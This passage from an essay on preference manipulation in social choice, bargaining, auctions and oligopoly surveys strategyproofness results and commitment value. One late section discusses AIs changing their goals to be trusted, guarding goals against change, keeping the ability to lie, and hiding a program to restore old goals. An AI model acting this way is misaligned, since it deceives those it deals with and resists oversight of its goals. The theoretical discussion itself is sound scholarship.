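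To apply the recipe to the mean rule, suppose Dora, Emil and Finn can all change their own ideals and will report honestly afterwards. Finn adopts an ideal of 100. Dora and Emil want to bring the budget back to 40, so they adopt ideals that add up to 20, say 10 each. The mean is then (10 + 10 + 100)/3 = 40. Dora and Emil have what they originally wanted, and Finn can't raise the budget any further. The new rule therefore sets the budget at 40 when the three enter 40, 40 and 60, whereas the plain mean would be 46.7.

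One can describe the new rule without mentioning self-modification. Let x be the budget at which nobody wants to change any further. Everyone whose original ideal is above x must have changed it to 100, since otherwise they would raise it further, and everyone whose original ideal is below x must have changed it to 0. Only people whose original ideal is exactly x can be in between. So with n people, x is the median of their n original ideals and n + 1 fixed values spaced evenly from 0 to 100. In the example, the fixed values are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. Adding the original ideals gives the list 0, 33.3, 40, 40, 60, 66.7, 100, whose median is 40.

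Social choice theorists call such added values phantoms. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) proves that a voting rule of this kind is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms given by a function fixed in advance. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), evenly spaced phantoms keep the result closest to the mean in the worst case. For example, if two people want 0 and one wants 100, the plain median is 0, but the median with evenly spaced phantoms is 33.3, the same as the mean. Applying the recipe to the mean rule therefore produces the strategyproof rule that stays closest to the mean in the worst case.

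The recipe doesn't always work this well. It produces another rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that rule too. If the theorem's conditions hold and nobody is a dictator, people can sometimes manipulate the new rule by lying, and therefore by adopting different preferences, no matter how much self-modification it was designed to account for.

In the three-voter election, for example, suppose the first voter ranks a first, c second and b last. Under the original rule, the third voter would switch from c to b to keep a from winning, and the first voter could then do nothing to stop b. The new rule therefore elects b. But if the first voter enters c as their favourite, two of the three voters appear to want c, and c wins. The first voter can therefore get a better result under the new rule by misreporting their preferences, or by adopting a preference for c before entering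 them.

The first voter's entry also affects which vote the computation casts for the third voter. When the first voter enters a, the computation moves the third voter's vote to b, and when the first voter enters c, it leaves that vote at c. So under the new rule, other agents' votes can change when one agent enters a different preference. A designer can prevent this by deciding in advance how to convert each preference an agent might enter, using beliefs about the other agents instead of their actual entries. The interface layer for the sealed-bid auction works this way, and honesty is again best only on average.

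The designer doesn't need an old rule to start from, either. The recipe produces a truthful rule when it succeeds, and the designer can search for the best truthful rule directly. For deterministic rules without payments, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this search is NP-complete even with two agents, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that seem hard. If the rule may use chance, linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find the best one, which always serves the designer's goal at least as well as the best deterministic rule.

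### Were the old rule's virtues ever available?

One objection to the recipe is that it may destroy whatever made the old rule attractive. Under the mean rule, everyone's ideal has equal influence on the budget. Under the new rule, Finn could raise his ideal from 60 to 90 without changing the budget. A defender of the recipe can reply that nothing has been lost, because if Dora, Emil and Finn can modify themselves, the mean rule would have led to 40 anyway, and their original ideals would not have had equal influence in practice.

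This is right if all three would have modified themselves, and done it well. If none of them would have, the mean rule would have delivered 46.7, and the new rule replaces that working compromise with the result of self-modifications that would never have happened. If only Finn would have, the mean rule would have given him a budget of 60, and the new rule protects Dora and Emil from this. The value of the mean rule's virtues therefore depends on how many agents can change themselves and would choose to.

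The reply also assumes the original standard. After everyone has adopted a new ideal, the mean rule still selects the average of people's ideals, because 40 is the true average of 10, 10 and 100. Someone who thinks a decision should respect the preferences people have when it is made could say that the rule has worked properly all along. This is hard to accept when two of the three ideals were adopted to cancel out the third.

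The reply understates the recipe's advantage because it covers only the budget. Liars keep their original ideals, so it makes no difference to them whether they or the software do the lying. But adopters who modify themselves under the mean rule end up wanting 10, 10 and 100, while under the new rule they still want 40, 40 and 60, which will make it much easier for them to agree on anything else.

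## How an adopted preference gains weight in averaging and bargaining

In the elections and budget votes discussed so far, people gained influence by changing their first choice or their ideal budget. Some rules also consider how strongly people want things. Under these rules, an agent can gain without changing its ranking, by changing only how much it prefers its first choice to its second and its second to its last.

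Which change in preferences benefits a person depends on the rule. Caring twice as much about everything helps them under one of the five rules below, makes no difference under three, and hurts them under the other.

### Scaling and adding

The simplest rule of this kind adds up everyone's utilities and picks the outcome with the highest total. But utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten gives the agent ten times the weight in the sum, even though the preferences they describe are the same.

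Relative utilitarianism avoids this by rescaling each agent's utilities before adding them, so that the agent's best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their main change was to drop the requirement that a group's preferences ignore how strongly its members feel.

Suppose Gina and Hugo have to choose between A, B and C, with these scaled utilities:

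```
            A       B       C
Gina        1       0.7     0
Hugo        0.1     1       0
total       1.1     1.7     0
```

Gina's 0.7 means that she finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Karni and Weymark (2024) measure strength of preference this way in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They acknowledge that comparing the numbers across people is a normative judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being.

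B wins 1.7 to 1.1. But if Gina comes to see B as no better than C, her value for B falls to 0 and A wins 1.1 to 1.0. She gains 0.3 by her original utilities, while Hugo drops from 1 to 0.1. Any value for B between 0 and 0.1 has the same effect, so she doesn't have to change her ranking.

Caring less about the compromise helps, but caring more about everything would not have helped her, because the scaling cancels it out. To get some outcome x, the most effective preference gives x a value of 1 and everything else 0. This works whenever x is less than 1 point behind the leader in the others' combined total, which is often the case in a group of two but happens only in close contests in a group of a thousand.

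Such a preference also avoids Finn's problem with the mean rule, where the successor he created would have reported something more extreme than he had planned. An agent that cares only about x can't do more for x than report that preference honestly.

Hugo can do the same. If he comes to value A at 0, A and B tie at 1.0, and neither he nor Gina can improve on this alone. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Gina's expected utility is 0.85 and Hugo's is 0.55 by their original preferences, for a total of 1.4, compared with 1.7 for B. Nobody wanted C, but comparing B with C showed that B was a good compromise for Gina. Once each values the other's favourite at 0, the rule can use only their first choices.

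Gina also takes a risk if she doesn't know Hugo's utilities. If he had valued A at 0, B at 0.9 and C at 1, her original preference would have produced B. With her new preference, A and C tie. By her original utilities, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, while B is worth 0.7.

### Sharing a single good

Suppose Gina and Hugo have to divide 100 units of a good. Gina's utility from x units is √x, and Hugo's is the number of units he gets. Gina is risk-averse. A coin toss for all 100 units has an expected utility of 5 for her, so she finds it only as good as getting 25 units for certain. Hugo finds it as good as getting 50. Both utility functions are concave, so an extra unit never adds more utility than the one before it. Hugo's linear function is the limiting case, in which every unit adds the same amount.

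If both are honest, relative utilitarianism gives Gina 25 and Hugo 75. Suppose Gina comes to value each of her first 99 units equally and any further units not at all. On her scale each of those 99 units is now worth 1/99, while each of Hugo's is worth 1/100, so the rule gives her 99. Hugo can protect himself by coming to want nothing beyond 50 units. Each of his first 50 is then worth 1/50, and if Gina's utility is concave, none of her units beyond the 50th can be worth that much, so he gets at least 50. Gina can protect herself in the same way, so both end up with 50.

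Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studied the general case, in which any number of agents divide several goods and may report any increasing concave utility function. He compared the results with an idealized market where everyone has equal income and prices balance supply and demand. Each agent buys the bundle they like best but may not ask for more of a good than exists. Every allocation this market could produce from the agents' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome when they report strategically. In the working-paper version, Sobel (1998) also gave conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes unless agents randomize. With only one good, there is nothing to trade, so the market splits it equally.

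### Nash bargaining

Bargaining can fail because either side can refuse a deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys several rules for this situation. The best known is John Nash's 1950 proposal that the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement.

If Gina and Hugo get nothing without a deal, the product of their utilities is √x × (100 − x), where x is Gina's share. This is largest when she gets 33.3. If her utility becomes linear, the product is x × (100 − x) and she gets 50. Her utility, measured by her original function, rises from 5.8 to 7.1.

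Giving Gina a slightly larger share increases the product of their utilities as long as it raises her utility by a larger percentage than it lowers Hugo's. At any given share, a linear utility function rises twice as fast in percentage terms as √x. Doubling all of Gina's utilities doesn't change these percentages, so caring more about everything makes no difference here either.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that economists' usual summary, that less risk-averse people are tougher bargainers, is too broad. Under Nash's rule, the outcome depends on the agent's attitude to gambles that could end in a breakdown or a bad deal. For example, suppose Gina's utility becomes x/4 for amounts up to 4 and √x − 1 for larger amounts. She would still treat every gamble between amounts above 4 as before, but her share rises from 33.3 to 37.4, because the difference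 in utility between a decent deal and a terrible one is now a larger part of her total utility.

Two other rules in Kıbrıs's survey are useful comparisons. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum possible utility. Gina gets 38.2 with her original preferences and 50 if her utility becomes linear. The egalitarian rule equalizes the two sides' gains in utility without rescaling them. If each unit they divide is worth 1 to both Gina and Hugo, they get 50 each. If each unit becomes worth 2 to Gina, she needs fewer units to match Hugo's gain and gets only 33.3. If it becomes worth half as much to her as it was at first, she gets 66.7.

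| Rule | What it does | Change that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Maximizes total utility | Caring more about everything |
| Relative utilitarianism | Maximizes total scaled utility | Caring only about what one can win |
| Nash | Maximizes the product of gains | Minding the risk of a breakdown less |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalizes fractions of the best possible gain | Minding the risk of a breakdown less |
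| Egalitarian | Equalizes gains | Being harder to please |

These are properties of formulas, and actual negotiations may work differently. Osborne (1985) analysed bargaining as a game of moves in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* and found that one side can end up worse off when the other becomes more risk-averse.

### When both sides distort

Gina's best change under Nash's rule doesn't depend on what Hugo does. *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) and *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) study agents whose rankings are public but whose attitudes to risk are private. If agents may report only concave utilities, each agent's dominant strategy is to report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking. For a single good, that function is linear, so the agents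 split the good equally.

If Hugo's utility were also √x, they would each get 50 by reporting honestly. Either of them could get 66.7 by being the only one to adopt a linear utility, but if both did, each would get 50 again.

A designer could apply the earlier method and build these changes into the rule. The new rule would replace every concave utility function with a linear one and then maximize the product. For a single good, this means splitting it equally whatever anyone reports. The new rule is strategyproof, but it does not use the information that distinguished Nash's rule from an equal split.

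With several goods, agents can also misreport which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered two agents who report concave utilities and say how to break ties. For a class of rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, he found that the equilibria include the same equal-income market outcomes.

Suppose there are 100 apples and 100 pears, and that in an equal-income market both kinds of fruit would have the same price. Gina would choose 75 apples and 25 pears, and Hugo would choose the reverse. In the corresponding equilibrium, both claim to care only about how many pieces of fruit they get. Hugo's claim guarantees him 100 pieces, so Gina can get at most 100, in any mix, and her claim limits him in the same way. Many divisions now tie, and they use the tie-break to choose the one they both really want, which is efficient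 even though both have lied.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends these results to larger groups and to public goods, assuming that people always prefer having some of every good to lacking one of them. It also gives examples without this assumption in which an equilibrium is inefficient, meaning another allocation would be better for one agent and no worse for the other.

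All these results assume concave reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why an agent willing to misrepresent itself would limit itself to risk-averse claims. If agents can also claim to enjoy risk, there is no longer a dominant strategy. In Gómez's game, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the two claims are incompatible in a certain technical sense. Neither side will accept less than the toss is worth to it, which is 25 units for Gina and 50 for Hugo, so every split that gives Gina between 25 and 50 is a possible equilibrium. The equal split, which the restriction to concave reports happened to select, is therefore the best for Gina in this larger set.

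### How much can a liar get?

In *Lying in negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong argues that every bargaining rule is maximally vulnerable to lying. If Hugo knows Gina's utility function and she reports it honestly, he can report the utility function of any possible partner and get the outcome the rule would choose for Gina and that partner. Armstrong concludes that under Nash's rule, the liar can choose any deal that both sides prefer to no deal.

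This is compatible with Gómez's observation that Nash's rule always gives each side at least half of its maximum utility as reported, which for an honest Gina means at least 25 units. Gómez assumes that both sides prefer any amount to nothing, while Armstrong lets Hugo claim anything. If Hugo claims that having no deal is as good for him as getting 97 units, only 3 are left to bargain over. If he also claims that every unit beyond 97 is worth the same to him, Gina gets a third of the 3, and Hugo gets 99.

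Armstrong's admissible outcomes are the items on Hugo's menu. Every rule, even a strategyproof one, gives him a menu, but a large menu does no harm if an honest report already gets him the best item on it. Armstrong recognizes this for random dictatorship, the earlier scheme of drawing one ballot and adopting its first choice. Hugo's report matters only if his ballot is drawn, and in that case he does best by naming his true favourite. Armstrong suspects that only variants of random dictatorship are strategyproof, and objects that they leave little room for gains from trade.

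Gibbard's 1977 theorem on lotteries is the exact version of this conjecture. It allows one more kind of scheme, such as drawing two outcomes at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard points out that this is strategyproof but isn't a random dictatorship. It can choose badly, since everybody may dislike both outcomes drawn. If there are at least three outcomes and the scheme must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other, it must be a lottery over dictators. If there must also never be another lottery that everyone prefers, it must be an ordinary dictatorship.

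Gibbard's voters submit rankings, but the rules in this section use utilities. Aanund Hylland proved the result that applies to these rules but never published it. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They assume that there are at least three outcomes and that agents may have any scaled utilities with a single favourite. Under these assumptions, a strategyproof rule that always chooses an outcome when it is everyone's favourite must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule depends only on first choices, so strength of preference has no effect.

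Random dictatorship can lead to poor outcomes. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 people have 1,000 different favourites but all share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never selects. For Gina and Hugo, a fair draw gives A or B with equal probability, the same result that relative utilitarianism gave after both had changed their own preferences.

Dutta and colleagues show that strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship exist if differences in utility can't be smaller than some fixed size. As that size shrinks towards zero, however, any such rules that converge approach random dictatorship. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even with a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

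### From reports to adopted preferences

All of this work studies what agents report while their preferences stay the same. The results about one agent's options also apply to adoption, because the rule receives the same input whether the agent lies or honestly reports an adopted preference. For example, Armstrong's liar could adopt the preferences he pretends to have. Hylland's theorem implies that, under its conditions, any rule that takes strength of preference into account will sometimes give an agent a reason to change how strongly it wants things.

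Adopting a preference also weakens some of the defences that Armstrong suggests. One side could inspect the other's code for its real values but, as with the mean rule, the other side may have edited them first. Hiding one's own utility function would help Hugo under relative utilitarianism, where Gina's change could backfire if she misjudged him, but not under Nash's rule with concave utilities, where becoming linear is her best move whatever his utility function is.

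The equilibrium results need further assumptions. Agents must change their preferences at the same time, without seeing each other's changes, and must be able to adopt the same range of preferences that the theorem lets them report. Under these assumptions, the result of Kannai and of Crawford and Varian carries over for a single good. An agent that has adopted linear preferences has no reason to misreport afterwards, because a linear report is the dominant strategy for it too.

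Gómez's equilibria are more fragile. In each one that ends in a negotiated split, each side gets exactly half of its maximum utility, measured by the preferences it reports. Under her original preferences, Gina may much prefer the deal to a coin toss for everything. But if she has really adopted the preference she reports, she is indifferent between the two, so she has no reason to avoid a claim that would force the toss.

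The fruit example has a similar problem. When Gina and Hugo falsely claim to care only about the number of pieces, they still know which fruit they like and can use that to break the tie. If they really stop caring about the difference between apples and pears, they have no reason to choose the division they originally wanted. Gina might end up with 75 pears and be content. To get the same result as lying, they would have to keep their old tastes as tie-breakers.

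## When others can see the change

In the cases so far, the others could learn about an agent's preferences only from its report. If they can also see what the agent has come to want, they may change their behaviour in response. Adopting a preference can then achieve something that falsely reporting it can't.

*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed the commitment value of decision rules in 1960. If others expect an agent to act in a certain way even when doing so leaves it worse off, they may act differently beforehand. For example, a threat of retaliation is more convincing from someone who visibly enjoys revenge than from someone who would first consider whether retaliating was worth it.

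### An auction with an entry fee

Suppose it costs 1 to enter a second-price auction. Ines values the item at 10, Jonas values it at 15, and each knows the other's value. If both enter, Jonas wins at a price of 10 and gains 15 − 10 − 1 = 4, while Ines loses her entry fee. Jonas therefore enters whether or not Ines does, and Ines stays out.

Now suppose that before either of them decides whether to enter, Ines visibly comes to value the item at 1,000. She will enter whatever Jonas does, because even a price of 15 is now far below what the item is worth to her. Jonas can see that he would lose both the auction and his fee, so he stays out. Ines wins at a price of zero and gains 10 − 0 − 1 = 9 by her original valuation.

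Merely claiming to value the item at 1,000 wouldn't have kept Jonas out. He knows that if her value is still 10, she has no reason to bid more than 10 once he has entered. He also knows that she would make the claim whether or not it was true, since she loses nothing by making it.

Ines didn't need to raise her value to 1,000. Any value above 16 would have made her sure to enter and Jonas sure to lose. The change is risky if Jonas might not notice it, because he would then enter and bid 15, and Ines would pay 15 plus the fee for an item originally worth 10 to her. Measured by that original value, she gains 9 if he notices and loses 6 if he doesn't, so the change is worthwhile if he notices more than 40% of the time.

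The outcome can be much worse if Jonas does the same. If both visibly come to value the item at 1,000, each wants to enter only if the other stays out. In one equilibrium, each enters 99.9% of the time, so almost always both enter and one of them pays 1,000.

The auction remains strategyproof. Whatever Jonas bids, and even if he doesn't bid, Ines can't do better by her original standard than to bid 10. With Jonas absent, a bid of 10 would also have won at a price of zero. Her change helped her because it kept Jonas from bidding, and strategyproofness covers what people bid but not whether they enter.

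If entry were free, Jonas could bid 15 without risk, and Ines would lose 5 by her original standard, like the bidder in the earlier auction. More generally, people who report honestly under a strategyproof rule have no reason to change their reports when they see someone else's preference change. If Finn publicly adopts an ideal budget of 100 under the median rule, Dora and Emil still do best to report 40.

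But this protection can be weak. Jonas cannot beat a bid of 1,000, so honest bidding gains him nothing, and an entry fee of one cent would be enough to stop him from bidding. A designer could restore the protection by collecting the bids first and charging the fee only to the winner. Jonas would then bid 14, and Ines would pay 15 in total.

### A market with two firms

Visible changes in preferences can also be profitable in an ordinary market. Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. They choose their outputs at the same time, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

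Now suppose the first firm comes to value each unit it sells at 3 more than the price, and the second firm can see this. If the second firm produces q₂, the first firm's best output under its new preference is (15 − q₂)/2. If the first firm produces q₁, the second firm's best output is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when the first firm produces 6 and the second produces 3. The price falls to 3, and the second firm earns 9. The first firm earns 18, which is 2 more than it earned when it was trying to maximise profit.

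This works only because the second firm cuts its output. If it had not noticed the change and had still produced 4, the first firm would have produced 5.5 and earned 13.75.

A lie would have worked even better if the second firm had believed it. A firm that still cared only about profit would respond to an output of 3 by producing 4.5, and would earn 20.25. The second firm therefore has good reason to distrust a mere announcement.

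Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel explain such gains by separating two effects of a changed preference. The direct effect comes from the agent's own behaviour, which no longer maximises its original payoff. The indirect effect comes from the response of the others. In this market, if the first firm values each unit at t more than the price, its profit is

```
16 + (4/3)t − (2/9)t²
```

which is highest when t is 3.

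The direct effect of a small change is negligible because the firm's original output was already the most profitable response to its rival, and small deviations from a maximum reduce profit very little. With the rival's output held at 4, a t of 0.3 lowers the firm's profit by only about 0.02, while a t of 3 lowers it by 2.25. The indirect effect is much larger when t is small. The rival cuts its output by a third of t, and each unit cut initially adds 4 to the first firm's profit, so profit rises at first by about 4/3 per unit of t.

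Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of the distortion leaves the player better off, as measured by the undistorted payoffs. The degree may be negative. For example, if a little altruism towards a rival would hurt a player, a little spite would generally help.

The theorem assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions, payoffs change smoothly, the equilibrium isn't at the edge of the range, and the others see the player's preference. If players have only a few actions, a slight change in preference may not change what anyone does.

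The theorem also holds only for "almost every game," and the exceptions include games in which the others' best actions don't depend on what the player does. Such games may be rare among all possible games, but designers create them on purpose when they choose strategyproof rules. The theorem is therefore more relevant to decisions around a strategyproof rule, such as whether to enter an auction, than to reports made under it.

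In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006) study what happens when players with higher actual payoffs become more common over time. In games like this market, everyone ends up overestimating the return to their own actions by the same amount. As the two firms' products become nearly identical, this amount approaches one fifth of the price at which nobody buys, or 2.4 here.

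### Hiring someone with different aims

An owner can get the same advantage without changing their own preferences by hiring a manager with different ones. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who care only about profit but may pay their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's incentives and then choose how much to produce.

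Paying for revenue makes a manager partly ignore production costs, so it works like a bonus on each unit sold. Suppose each unit costs 5 to make and the price is 17 − Q, which leaves the same margin of 12 − Q as before. In equilibrium, both owners put 52% of the weight on profit and 48% on revenue, which is equivalent to a bonus of 2.4 per unit. Each firm produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if both managers had maximised profit. But if only one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, that owner would earn 10.24.

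If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, the owners do the opposite. Each wants a manager who visibly prefers high prices, because the rival will then raise its prices too, and both firms earn more than they would by maximising profit. Sklivas (1987) found the same contrast between the two kinds of competition. The advantage shrinks as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist doesn't have it at all because there is no rival to influence.

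Fershtman and Judd note that an owner can resist this kind of influence by ordering its manager to produce a fixed amount, because the rival then can't gain by distorting its own manager's incentives. When demand is certain, both owners can therefore use fixed orders and earn 16. When demand is uncertain, owners want managers who can respond to it, but such managers will also respond to their rivals.

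The owners never stop wanting profit, so we should clearly judge the result by their standard. Users who give a software agent a persona are in a similar position.

### When everyone chooses a preference

Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, in *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, generalize the idea to games in which every player can adopt any preference. Players have material payoffs, which play the role of the original standard here, and mental states, which are the preferences they act on. A combination of actions is a mental equilibrium if there are mental states that satisfy two conditions:

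- Given these mental states, no player wants to change their action.
- No player could adopt a different mental state and thereby reach a new equilibrium with a higher material payoff.

Winter and colleagues stress that the emotion behind a mental state must be genuine for the commitment to be credible. They imagine a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled. If the other passengers leave quietly, the passenger probably will too. But a passenger who hears that an acquaintance got a seat on another flight by being assertive will quickly become genuinely angry.

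In the prisoner's dilemma, it can help two players to really prefer doing whatever the other does. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −4. Selfish players both defect, but cooperation is a mental equilibrium if both players have this preference for matching. If one of them became selfish again and defected, the other would defect too, and the selfish player would get 1 instead of 4.

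Unconditional kindness doesn't work as well. Suppose the lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −4, and both players care about each other's payoff as much as their own. They will cooperate, but each would also cooperate with a defector, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1, so either player could gain by becoming selfish. Winter and colleagues show that the same problem arises in this game whatever fixed weights the players give to the two payoffs.

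Mental equilibrium is very permissive. In a two-player game, any outcome qualifies if each player gets at least what they could guarantee on their own. With four or more players, every outcome qualifies under the simplest definition, though Winter and colleagues also propose a stricter one. Mental equilibrium is therefore more useful for identifying which preferences could support an outcome than for predicting what will happen.

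Visible preferences offer no advantage in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The amounts the two players can guarantee themselves add up to everything available. If one player got more than their guarantee, the other would get less than theirs and could have done better by securing it.

Players also gain nothing by adopting different preferences if nobody can see anyone else's mental state. Mental equilibrium then reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. This is another form of the earlier equivalence between lying about a preference and adopting it.

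### Seeing imperfectly

In practice, others may see a change but be unsure about it. Winter and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs in which players can be either selfish or reciprocal. Selfish players always defect. Reciprocal players cooperate if they read the other player as reciprocal, but they may misread them. Against a reciprocal opponent, the average payoffs in this model are:

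| Accuracy of reading | Being reciprocal | Being selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.84 | 2.60 |
| 80% | 2.76 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Being reciprocal is worthwhile only if players can read each other's character with more than about 69% accuracy. The 70–80% that Wapner gives for current lie detection would be just enough, if reading character is no harder than spotting a lie. But even at 80% accuracy, the first player to become reciprocal in a selfish group earns 0 on average instead of 1, because they sometimes cooperate with a defector by mistake.

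People seem to have some ability to read each other. Winter and colleagues cite data from a television game show that ends in a similar dilemma. After the contestants talk, their choices are significantly correlated. The correlation fits Winter and colleagues' model, but it doesn't show how accurately the contestants read each other.

The market example has no such threshold. Suppose the second firm notices the first firm's new preference half the time and otherwise produces 4, and the first firm knows whether the second has noticed. Placing an extra value of 3 on each unit would now lose the first firm 0.125 on average, but an extra value of 1.4 would gain it 0.47. If the chance of being noticed is small, the best change is small but not zero.

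Heifetz and colleagues find a similar pattern in the long run. Biased preferences survive when players see each other's preferences in only some interactions, or when players can give up some payoff to send misleading signals about their own. But other researchers they cite find that maximising one's actual payoff is stable when preferences are completely invisible.

### Would an AI change its goals to be trusted?

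According to a well-known argument, AI systems would try *not* to change their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. This would be a disaster by the agent's original goals, so a sufficiently capable agent would guard against such changes. Omohundro expects almost all powerful AI systems to reason this way.

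He allows three exceptions. A system might have a goal that refers to its own goals, or it might save a lot of storage space by deleting part of a goal that it expects never to need. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. A system might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and then show this desire to potential attackers.

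Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the third exception much further. (The strong orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, whatever the environment.) In one of their examples, Alice could do something worth 10 to an AI, which promises her a reward that would leave it 3 worse off. Once she had helped, the AI would have no reason to keep its promise. Alice expects this, so she doesn't help. But if the AI visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, she helps, it keeps its promise, and it ends up 7 better off by its original goals.

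If keeping the promise leads to a better result by the AI's original goals, why doesn't the AI keep those goals and pay anyway? Miller and colleagues answer that the better result depends on the change itself. Alice responds to what she can see of the AI's goals before she helps, and under the original goals she would see an AI that had no reason to pay her.

The argument doesn't contradict Omohundro's, because in both, the AI's goals before a change are the standard for judging it. Self-modification usually looks bad by that standard, but it can look good if others respond to it, as Kavka's billionaire does.

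The disagreement is about how often such changes would be worthwhile. Omohundro calls his exceptions odd cases, while Miller and colleagues believe an AI would benefit in a vast number of situations. *AI prediction case study 5* separates the claim that an AI could have the drives Omohundro describes from the claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence for the weaker claim. Similarly, the promise example shows only that an AI could have a reason to change its goals. Whether it is likely to do so depends on how much it needs others' cooperation, whether they can check its goals, what it would lose by changing them, and what alternatives it has. For example, if the AI could hand the reward to a trusted third party in advance, Alice would not need to inspect its goals.

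Checking an AI's goals may be the hardest part. As the market example showed, convincing others of a change can benefit an agent more than making it. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also consider an AI that really changes its goals but hides a program that will later restore the old ones. The changed AI wouldn't want its old goals restored, so it would spend resources searching for such a program. Other agents might still worry that it had missed one, which would make the change less valuable.

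Being visibly unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the surrounding fields, which does limited damage. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, and destroys it. An AI that cared enough about avoiding this would rather keep the ability to lie, even if everyone knew it could.

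The drive to preserve goals can also work against an AI's original goals once it has changed them. Miller and colleagues imagine two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change served the goals the AIs had at the time, but the first AI ends up hating the paperclips it originally wanted.

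It could have prevented this by also giving itself, in the first change, a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But its ally might then trust it less, because the more firmly an AI protects its original goals, the less reason others have to believe in its new ones.

In the paper's preprint, Miller and colleagues consider an extreme case in which many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. If each can gain a slight advantage by caring more about whatever makes others treat it well, they may end up caring about almost nothing else. This is a harsher version of what happened to the two owners whose profits fell from 16 to 11.52. The AIs would do better to agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to break the agreement in a way that only the neighbour it wanted to influence could see.

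## When changing one's preferences costs something

If outcomes are judged by the preferences an agent adopts, an agent that can change its preferences for free can make any outcome look perfect. This no longer holds if changing them is expensive enough. An agent that would have to pay 2,000 to value an item at 1,000 does better to keep its current preferences, even when judged by the new ones.

Economists have studied this case in detail under the name of ex ante investment, which means spending money or effort before a collective decision to make some outcome worth more to oneself. A builder may draw up plans for a plot of land before bidding on it, and a worker may train for a job before applying. The agent starts with a utility function u, pays c to change it to v, and then takes part in the mechanism. If the outcome is x and the agent pays p, it ends up with

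```
v(x) − p − c
```

This is the adopted standard minus the cost of the change. The literature assumes that the mechanism designer also counts the new value, because a plot with good plans really is worth more.

### Profit and welfare in one auction

Kira is a builder bidding for a plot in a second-price auction. The plot is worth 10 to her, but for 4 she can draw up plans that make it worth 20. Her only rival, Leo, values it at 15 and bids 15.

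Without the plans, Leo gets the plot and Kira gains nothing. With them, she wins, pays 15 and gains 20 − 15 − 4 = 1. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's value for the outcome minus any investment costs, also rises by 1, from 15 to 16. (Payments cancel out, because the seller receives what the bidder pays.)

If Leo's value were 17, the plans would leave Kira 1 worse off and lower total welfare by 1. If it were 5, she would win with or without the plans, and they would raise both her gain and total welfare by 6. Her gain and total welfare always change by the same amount because, if she wins, she pays what the plot is worth to Leo. Her gain therefore equals total welfare minus Leo's value, and she can't affect Leo's value.

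The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this to any collective decision. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss it causes the others, which is the most they could have got without it minus what they get now. If everyone is honest, an agent that invests c ends up with

```
v(x) − p − c = [v(x) + others' value for x − c] − others' best total without the agent
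```

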